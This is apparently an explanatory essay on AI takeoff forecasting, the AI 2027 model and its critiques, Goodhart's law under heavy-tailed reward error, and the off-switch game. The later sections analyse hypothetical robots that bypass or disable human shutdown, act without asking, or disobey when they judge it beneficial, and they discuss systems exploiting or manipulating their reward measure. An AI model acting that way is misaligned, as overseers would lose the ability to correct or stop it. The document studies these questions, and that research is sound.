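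Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance, but a participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found them weak. The participant argued that spare computing power and unread text could give a new system a sudden boost only once, and that cheaper hardware helps every software project. They concluded that the case for a fast transition had to rest on a huge increase in optimization power.

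### One quantity called intelligence

The equation also works only if intelligence is a single quantity with a scale. In 2017 the information scientist Sebastian Benthall objected that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way. Benthall instead used an agent's ability to predict its surroundings, which can be measured, and argued that an agent can improve this only so far by rewriting its own code. For example, somebody who has seen 100 tosses of a biased coin can estimate its bias to within about 5 percentage points. Once they have used all 100 tosses properly, they need 300 more to halve the error. So recalcitrance rises steeply for an agent that cannot get more data. This is a good objection to the idea that a machine could become superintelligent without gathering new data. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a system can set itself exercises and check the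 answers.

Whether recalcitrance is constant or falling also depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. An Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, rises by 400 points whenever the odds against a given opponent improve tenfold. A program that gains 50 points a year is improving linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. The date on which it first beats the world champion is the same on either scale, so a forecast of a definite event is safer than a forecast of an "explosion".

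Thorstad, who criticised the power-seeking theorems, also argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess. The chess example depends on measuring skill on the Elo scale. His evidence that ideas get harder to find is more solid. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping chip density doubling regularly takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

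### From recalcitrance to r

Later models, such as those of the researcher Tom Davidson, replace recalcitrance with a parameter r, which people can at least try to estimate. This parameter is the number of times software doubles when the total research put into it doubles, where "software" means how much useful work AI can do on a given stock of chips.

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Each time software doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month. By the definition of r, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of software, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before.

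If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before. Starting from 12 months, the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 41 months. If r is 1/2, they take 12, 24 and 48 months, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. The claim is that growth speeds up for as long as r stays above 1. Nobody expects it to become infinite, because r would have to fall at some point as software approached its limits.

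In the chip study, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, over forty-odd years. Chip density doubled about 20 times in the same period, so r for chips was roughly 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but at a rate that would still have allowed accelerating growth if the chips had been doing the research. Anyone arguing against an explosion has to show that r is below 1, and rising difficulty alone doesn't show this. The figure for chips is also no guide to r for AI software.

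The derivation left out experiments, which need computing power as well as researchers. Let research output be L^a · E^(1−a), where L is the labour of human and AI researchers and E is the computing power available for experiments. If E is fixed, doubling L multiplies output by only 2^a, and growth speeds up only if r is above 1/a, which is 2 when a = 1/2.

If computing power is a strict bottleneck, meaning that each idea needs a fixed amount of it, extra AI researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use. Growth then slows whatever the value of r. But better software may let a lab run the same experiment on fewer chips, which would ease the bottleneck as research goes on.

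Other kinds of work can be bottlenecks too. A commenter on a post by Kwa about coding at Anthropic considered staff who originally spent half their time on work other than coding. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding could at most double their output.

### The curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Nearly a million people visited the website within weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the story's authors, said this was faster than the team expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had a median forecast of 2028 for the intelligence explosion, and other members had later medians. Readers could think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

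One appendix forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its simpler method used time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people an hour. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland set the required horizon at 10 years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months. Each gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

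The write-up gave this rule in words and the code applied it, but no equation appeared in print. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked it out. titotal is a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. The doubling times form a geometric series,

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

and the horizon after t months is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon does not appear in the sum at all. With the same doubling times, the curve reaches infinity on the same day for an AI that can do an hour's work and for one that can do a nanosecond's.

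We can see how much this matters by calculating how long it takes to reach Lifland's threshold, counting 2,000 working hours in a year:

| Horizon at the start | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the AI 60 billion times worse at the start delays the superhuman coder by 13 years on the exponential curve and by 8 months on the superexponential one. A Reddit user had already tried a nanosecond starting point in the public simulation code, which prompted titotal to look at the curve more closely. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035 because many runs did not use the superexponential curve.

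The infinity alone does not refute the model, as titotal said, because an approximation can be good for a while and absurd later. The table shows that today's level of ability hardly affects the forecast, a premise that few readers could have found in the prose. The forecast depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10%, and the original model included no uncertainty in the 10% and no justification for it.

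The model added the effect of AI speeding up its own development to every curve, separately from the 10% shrinkage per doubling, so even the curve labelled "exponential" was superexponential. The 10% therefore needed its own reasons, although r = 1.18 would produce the same shrinkage. titotal examined the reasons given. One was that the delay between training a model and releasing it had shortened, but this makes recent progress look faster than it was. Another was that METR's data showed a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, against 7 months for 2019–2025. This came from few data points, and a single step up to a faster exponential would fit them just as well.

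The most interesting argument was that long tasks differ less from each other than short ones do, so somebody who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one. titotal doubted this because short tasks have far more tutorials and worked examples. Nobody has measured which view is right.

titotal also ran the model backwards. If its equation for AI's help with research is right for 2025 onwards, it should give sensible values for the past. It implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Lastly, titotal fitted two curves with three free parameters each to the historical time horizons. They were almost indistinguishable on the data. By 2030 one was infinite and the other had reached a few months.

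The forecasters preferred a more elaborate method, which began by forecasting when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. In their write-up, they fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, but titotal found that the simulation did not use it. Instead, the forecasters entered their own dates, which Lifland described as "informed" by the curve.

### The reply and the revisions

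Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments, conceded several errors and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They dropped the argument about release delays and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical path. They also agreed to clarify that the "exponential" case sped up and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement.

They stood by their main points. They argued that no data exist for some of the most important factors, so a forecaster has to estimate them by judgement or leave them out, which is also a guess. They considered their model the least bad one available. They still thought superexponential growth was plausible, especially for very long tasks, since going from 100 years to 1,000 seems easier than going from one day to ten. They said that without superexponential growth, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was much less likely,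 but the chance was still more than 10%.

titotal replied with another calculation. Near its end the curve goes from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. What could change so much in five weeks, when the lab would have nearly the same chips, data and staff?

One commenter thought that "the authors, who are smart people, feel this is about right" was real evidence, but of a different kind from trend extrapolation, and that the presentation had blurred the two. Lifland partly agreed, and said he had hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because it might lead people to dismiss the forecast. Another commenter saw the equations as a check that the story did not contradict reasonable assumptions, which is a respectable use. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* defended the forecast on one point, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close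 a match with past data.

Publishing the code made the criticism possible, but someone also had to write down the equation. *The practical value of flawed models* is by a person who had gone through the simulation and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but who still missed how strange the curve was.

The revised model of mid-2025 treated the 10% as uncertain, and its medians moved to 2029 and 2030, still leaving a chance of about 25–40% by the end of 2027. titotal objected that the new version gave superexponential growth about a 90% chance of starting eventually. The dispute over the curve's shape continued, and by August 2026 the team itself listed it among the method's "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about whether the trend is superexponential,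 and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Measuring the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to look for the feedback loop directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

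In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. He still considers the central finding significant because METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

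Google DeepMind found something different at its own lab. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. The two labs may differ, or they may have measured different things, since a lab can automate much of its coding and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

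Neither result measures r, because progress can double in speed while AI takes over more of the research, even if r is 1/2. Once AI has taken over everything it can, the doublings start to take longer again. Estimating r would require tracking research input and software progress over several doublings, and separating AI's contribution from that of extra chips.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks more computing power could still explain the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, one published model gives a speed-up of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. A lab whose researchers had become more productive would also have good reason to buy them more computing power.

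Tadepalli also doubts the reported gains in individual productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. This follows if making everyone 7 times as fast is worth as much as having 7² = 49 times as many people, since 1/49 is about 2%. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use its frontier models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a factor of only 1.3.

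That is a useful check on the polls, but the two figures have different baselines. GPT-5.2 was already helping with research, and the question excludes whatever it contributed. The true factor for AI as a whole could be well above 1.3 and still far below 7.

Bostrom's use of a single quantity creates another problem. An index of benchmarks mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons in the AI 2027 scenario with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were 111 and 114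 times as long as those in the data. An AI can therefore have a horizon of weeks on one set of tasks and an hour on another, and a growth equation needs to specify which horizon drives research.

### If the forecast comes true

The AI Futures Project took METR's estimate as a reason to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated the estimate into a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone, about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

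Less than three months earlier, the team's model had implied a probability of less than 4% for this speed-up, even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. One of the team's methods was to keep the model and discard the simulated futures that did not match the speed-up, which would leave fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027, and it was later if the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. This procedure is valid if the model has the right structure and only its parameter values were off. But a result this improbable under the model is also some evidence against its structure, and filtering cannot take that into account. The team looked for structural mistakes but reached no firm conclusion. It also tried simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast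 does not depend on the filtered model alone.

If a superhuman coder arrived in mid-2027, that would support the conclusion of AI 2027 and count heavily against the slow growth curves, but it would give little reason to prefer the curve that reaches infinity in 45 months over the other fast curves. titotal had drawn six curves that someone could defend with the data of 2025, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never. Using Jurkovic's threshold, the curve that came closest to mid-2027 was an ordinary exponential that assumed the fast pace of 2024–2025 would continue.

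The early evidence on the time between doublings does not favour the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Under that assumption, a year after the start of the original curve, the next doubling should have taken about 3.3 months, even before counting any help from AI research. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. That was faster than their previous estimate of 5.5 months, so they moved their forecasts earlier, but it was close to the doubling time at the start of the curve. These are rough estimates from a revised set of tasks, and a 10% change is hard to see in so few data points.

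In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November, the speed-up from AI research was ahead of the scenario. Under the team's latest equations, a speed-up that large had less than a one-in-25 chance. The view that AI would soon accelerate its own development had gained a good deal of support.

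## Goodhart's law: when selecting on a proxy stops helping

An index of benchmarks is a proxy, something people measure because they cannot directly measure what they care about. The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. Most people know the version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In arguments about AI, people often restate the law as the claim that a powerful optimizer will destroy whatever its measure used to track.

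Garrabrant distinguished four ways for a proxy to fail. Height and skill at basketball illustrate all of them:

- Regressional: tall people tend to play better, but the tallest person in a large group is usually not the best player.
- Causal: somebody who wants to grow taller takes up basketball, because players are tall.
- Extremal: the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
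- Adversarial: players who know that a team picks by height lie about theirs.

We can't tell from the slogan which of these will happen or how bad the result will be. Suppose an AI writes a million plans for making AI safe, experts rate them all, and we pick the highest-rated one. Two people who accept Goodhart's law could still disagree about how good that plan is. One might expect it to be no better than a random plan, because the rating was the target. The other might expect the rating to be too generous, but the plan to still be better than the highest-rated of a hundred. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describe how Thomas first took the law to mean that hard enough optimization for an imperfect proxy always fails. He then came across a mathematical argument for the second view, but later decided that it was too optimistic.

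### True value plus error

Thomas and Kwa write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. For the plans, U is the experts' rating and V is how good a plan really is. They model optimization as selecting only the options with U above a threshold t, then raising t.

In the optimistic argument, V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected true value of an option with score u is then

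E[V | U = u] = u · Cov(U, V)/Var(U) = u/2

because the covariance of U and V is 1 and the variance of U is 2. The best of a hundred plans has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. For the best of a million, the figures are 6.9 and 3.4. The score is always twice as high as it should be, but harder selection still finds better plans.

The slogan is also true here in the sense that the score becomes a poor guide to which of the top plans is best. Among plans that score above a high threshold, the correlation between score and true value shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign because the true value still rises with the threshold.

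### Heavy tails

The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, fewer than one in a hundred of those above 4 also exceed 5. If the probability of an error above x is instead 1/x³, about half do. A distribution has a heavy tail if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(cx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive c.

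To see the effect, suppose half the plans are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). A good plan scores above t if its error is above t − 1, while a bad one needs an error above t. With a 1/x³ tail and a threshold of 10, good plans pass (10/9)³ = 1.37 times as often as bad ones, so they make up 58% of those that pass. The table gives this share for three kinds of error:

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Error with a 1/x³ tail |
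|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With the heavy tail, selection helps at first, but the benefit then fades until a top-scoring plan is hardly more likely to be good than one picked at random, because nearly all of its score is error. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proved that the three patterns hold generally when the error is independent of the true value and the true value has an upper limit.

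The general theorem for heavy tails appears in a paper that grew out of the forum post. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assume that:

1. V and X are independent.
2. V has a finite average.
3. X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors is very large, one huge error is nearly always responsible.
4. V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p above 1, t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

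Then E[V | U ≥ t] goes to E[V] as t rises, so the expected true value returns to its average.

The proof divides the high-scoring options by their true value. If V is ordinary, the error must make up almost the whole score. The error's tail is so flat that the error is almost as likely to exceed t as t − 1, so V keeps roughly the distribution it had before selection. If V is very low, which is already unusual, the error must be even larger. If V is moderately high, both V and the error must be large. With a 1/x³ tail, the probability that one number is above 100 is one in a million, but the probability that two are both above 50 is about one in 16 billion. If V makes up nearly the whole score, it must be very large, which by the fourth assumption is much rarer than an equally large error. Almost all the high-scoring options therefore have an ordinary true value.

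A companion theorem shows that when the error X has a light tail, meaning that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, and the true value V has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit as selection on the proxy gets stronger. Normal errors meet the light-tail condition, but neither theorem covers exponential errors.

Some readers objected to the word "catastrophic". One pointed out that ending up where you started is not very bad, and imagined an AI company concluding from the theorem that optimization does no harm. Thomas and Kwa replied that they were echoing "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a network losing an old skill while learning a new one. They also argued that failing to improve on the average could itself be disastrous if the average action of a very capable system puts the world in a random state. "Catastrophic" is therefore another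 everyday word with a technical meaning, and the theorem itself does not imply an outcome worse than average.

### Why a penalty may not help

Developers usually do more than pick the best of many answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's choices between answers scores what the AI writes. Training raises this score, while a penalty, usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the AI close to its original behaviour. If training raises the probability of a rare kind of answer from q to α, the divergence is roughly α · ln(α/q).

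Suppose the rewards have a 1/x³ tail, so a reward above 1,000 originally has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and produces a divergence of about 0.16. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but produces a divergence of only about 0.0003. The AI can therefore get a very high average reward while almost all its answers stay the same and the penalty nearly vanishes. With a standard normal tail, raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to 1% would produce a divergence of about 5,000.

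Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the reward has a heavy tail and a finite average, but not that training finds them. They think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case the true value might still rise.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by using a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large increases in probability. One common version is about 11.5 for the first change above and 18.4 for the second, so it rises where the KL divergence falls. Kwa's side noted in the forum comments that a related penalty is restrictive in practice, because it stops the AI from becoming vastly more likely than the original model to take any particular action. It will probably be useful only if the original model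 is already capable.

### Measuring the tails

Neither the pessimist nor the optimist had specified the tail of the error distribution. Once Thomas and Kwa did, people could look for it in data. Thomas and Kwa could also use their model to restate a disagreement about using AI for alignment research. John Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano and Jan Leike about whether people can evaluate plans much more easily than they can produce good ones, which in the model becomes a question about the errors in people's ratings.

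Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They gave each model 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave Starling another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavy tail, but its scores on the chat model's text, a more realistic test, showed no sign of one.

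These tests measured U, the whole score, because nobody had true values to subtract from it. A light-tailed score is evidence, but not proof, that the error is light-tailed too. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) plotted 5,000 scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for each of two partial answers to a competition problem. The upper tails closely matched a normal curve.

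*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails that range from light to heavy across 500 prompts. This is compatible with Kwa's finding, although the two seem to conflict, because they define heavy tails differently. *Best-of-Tails* rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers crowd near the maximum. A score with a maximum cannot have a heavy tail in Kwa's sense.

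Tails are also hard to measure. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied scores from a program that rates how toxic a text is. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's input seemed to make the tail much heavier, but with 30,000 prompts the effect shrank to about a thirtieth of its size. The raw scores also seemed to have very heavy tails, because they are probabilities and pile up just below 1, but this appearance went away when Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues avoided this problem by using unbounded rewards.

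Gui and colleagues tested this directly by having reward models pick the best of N answers to tasks with checkable answers, and recording how often the chosen answer was correct as N grew. Selection was rarely harmful across 65 combinations of task, language model and reward model, and every harmful case was in code generation. In a separate test, none of the reward models did significantly worse with larger N when given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answers to maths problems, without the questions, its accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by about 6 percentage points by N = 256.

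Such tests can miss a flaw that affects only the top thousandth of scores, because it has little effect until somebody picks from about a thousand answers. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the error was mildly heavy-tailed, so selection must eventually stop helping, but results were still improving at N = 512.

### Errors that depend on the true value

In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that optimizing hard against small reward models first raised and then lowered the true score. This should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than open ones.

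Thomas and Kwa openly stated the independence premise and called it strong. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, one of them guessed that a weaker condition might be enough, such as a light-tailed error at every level of true value. They later found a counterexample, which the 2024 paper includes in a footnote. In it, the true value V is standard normal. If V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error. To score above 10, a plan without error needs a V more than ten standard deviations above the mean. A plan with V = 1 needs an error above 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations. Almost all the top scorers are therefore plans with V between −1 and 1, and the expected true value stays finite however high the threshold is.

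The footnote gives the limit as 0, the average, but the correct limit is 1. With normal errors, selection favours the highest values in the ordinary range, as it favoured good plans in the table. The counterexample still works, since the light-tailed theorem would imply unlimited true value. Selection fails here because the measure is perfectly accurate about the best plans.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can make selection harmful with nothing but normal distributions. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common. Right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.25. Above a score of 2, right answers are about three times as common as wrong ones. Above 5 they are equally common, and above 8 wrong answers are about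 60 times as common. If μ is the average score, σ the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This is about 3,000 answers here, but only about 7 if the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. Both cases are light-tailed, so it would be wrong to advise optimizing as hard as possible whenever errors have light tails. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the problem. In one simulation where selection backfired, Gui and colleagues found that the score's ranking accuracy was still as high as 83%.

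Heavy-tailed error can also do more harm when it depends on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the true value is small. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the expected true value falls to its minimum instead of returning to its average. Within this family of examples, it falls faster when the tails are lighter.

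### When a system looks for flaws

In the model, selection picks up error by chance. One reviewer of the forum post praised its use of real mathematics but found this assumption implausible for the cases people worry about. For example, smiles usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of inanimate copies of smiling faces. Similarly, a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation can get a top rating from an expert regardless of its quality.

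Independence is therefore the first premise to fail when a system searches for flaws in its measure. If a persuasive bad plan takes less effort to produce than a good one, large errors will coincide with low true value. Tails measured from random samples also become less informative, because a search can find outputs that such samples would almost never contain. Kwa and colleagues tried such a search on Starling, using a method that alters a text bit by bit to raise its score. An AI that gave their highest-scoring text in 1% of its responses would diverge from the original model by about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is reassuring about that method, but nobody can search every possible text, and they acknowledge that a stronger search might find worse flaws.

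The next doubtful premise is that the proxy stays fixed. This premise fails if the system can win over the raters or edit the program that computes the score. Developers can also change the proxy, for example by capping rewards, which rules out heavy tails. But a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that error also arises because a trained system does not fully satisfy even its own training objective.

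Treating value as a single number is harmless for a maths problem, where an answer is right or wrong, but harder to defend for a plan that affects both safety and cost. Suppose the true value is A + B and the proxy measures only A, so the error is −B. Selecting for A does not harm B if the two vary independently, but it does if a system can raise A by giving up B. A commenter on the forum post described a result of this kind by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who assume that every improvement makes something else worse. Under this assumption, an optimizer whose objective includes only some of the things people value sacrifices the rest, but the outcome is fairly good if people proceed gradually and keep changing which of those things it works on. The commenter thought the assumption too strong, since in reality some changes improve several things at once.

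## The off-switch game and learning preferences: the assumption of a rational human

Goodhart's law is a problem for an AI that pursues a fixed measure of what people want. One proposed remedy is an AI that instead aims at whatever a certain person wants, starts out unsure what that is, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small model to show that such an AI, unlike most maximizers, can have a reason to let the person switch it off.

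The model has a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. Act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. Propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

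The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, so both get the same payoff. A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting is therefore worth whichever is larger, U or 0. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as the robot would get by acting, and at least as much as it would get by switching itself off. The same must then be true of the averages:

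E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to the human, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks positive and negative values of U are both possible.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the robot whenever the action would do harm. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch enabled.

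The robot gains from waiting because the human's choice carries information about U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth 1 on average and acting would be worth 2, so the robot would do better to act.

### When the human makes mistakes

The theorem openly assumes a rational human. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

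0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would do harm by acting alone. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Its incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

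*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar version, with a human who is rational with a fixed probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the human errs 27% of the time when U is ±5, 12% when it is ±10, and less than once in 20,000 decisions when it is ±50.

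If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(C)

The slope is how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as U rises, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choices depend on U, and it is zero when the robot is certain of U. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. Their example is a car that drives an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends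 on only five statistics.

Even if the human is reliable, a robot that can misunderstand the answer may choose not to ask. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant that could book a hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mishears yes as no, or no as yes, with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e. The assistant therefore books without asking if e is above about 1.2%.

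A small cost of asking would have the same effect. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes, one at a time, the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that feedback is free. Small changes to each can produce a robot that is not corrigible, meaning it does not let people correct it or switch it off. The post also suggests that nearly corrigible behaviour may still prevent the worst outcomes. This fits the model in which people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are large, but not one in which they fail to recognize a disaster.

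Neth also questions the assumptions that the robot maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. Such agents are therefore not guaranteed to leave their off switches enabled, but this does not show that they would often disable them.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) keeps the human perfectly rational but lets each player know things that the other doesn't. The robot then sometimes avoids shutdown. For example, it may know from a log that a software update is safe, while the human hasn't seen the log and would cancel the update. A robot that acts in the human's interest then has a reason to install the update anyway.

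Such disobedience can be useful. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what the person wants can always do better than one that follows orders literally. In the first example, if the human errs half the time, deferring is worth 1 and acting is worth 2. But the robot needs a good model of the person, and they also studied what happens when its model is bad. They suggested that robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

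### Carey's sign error

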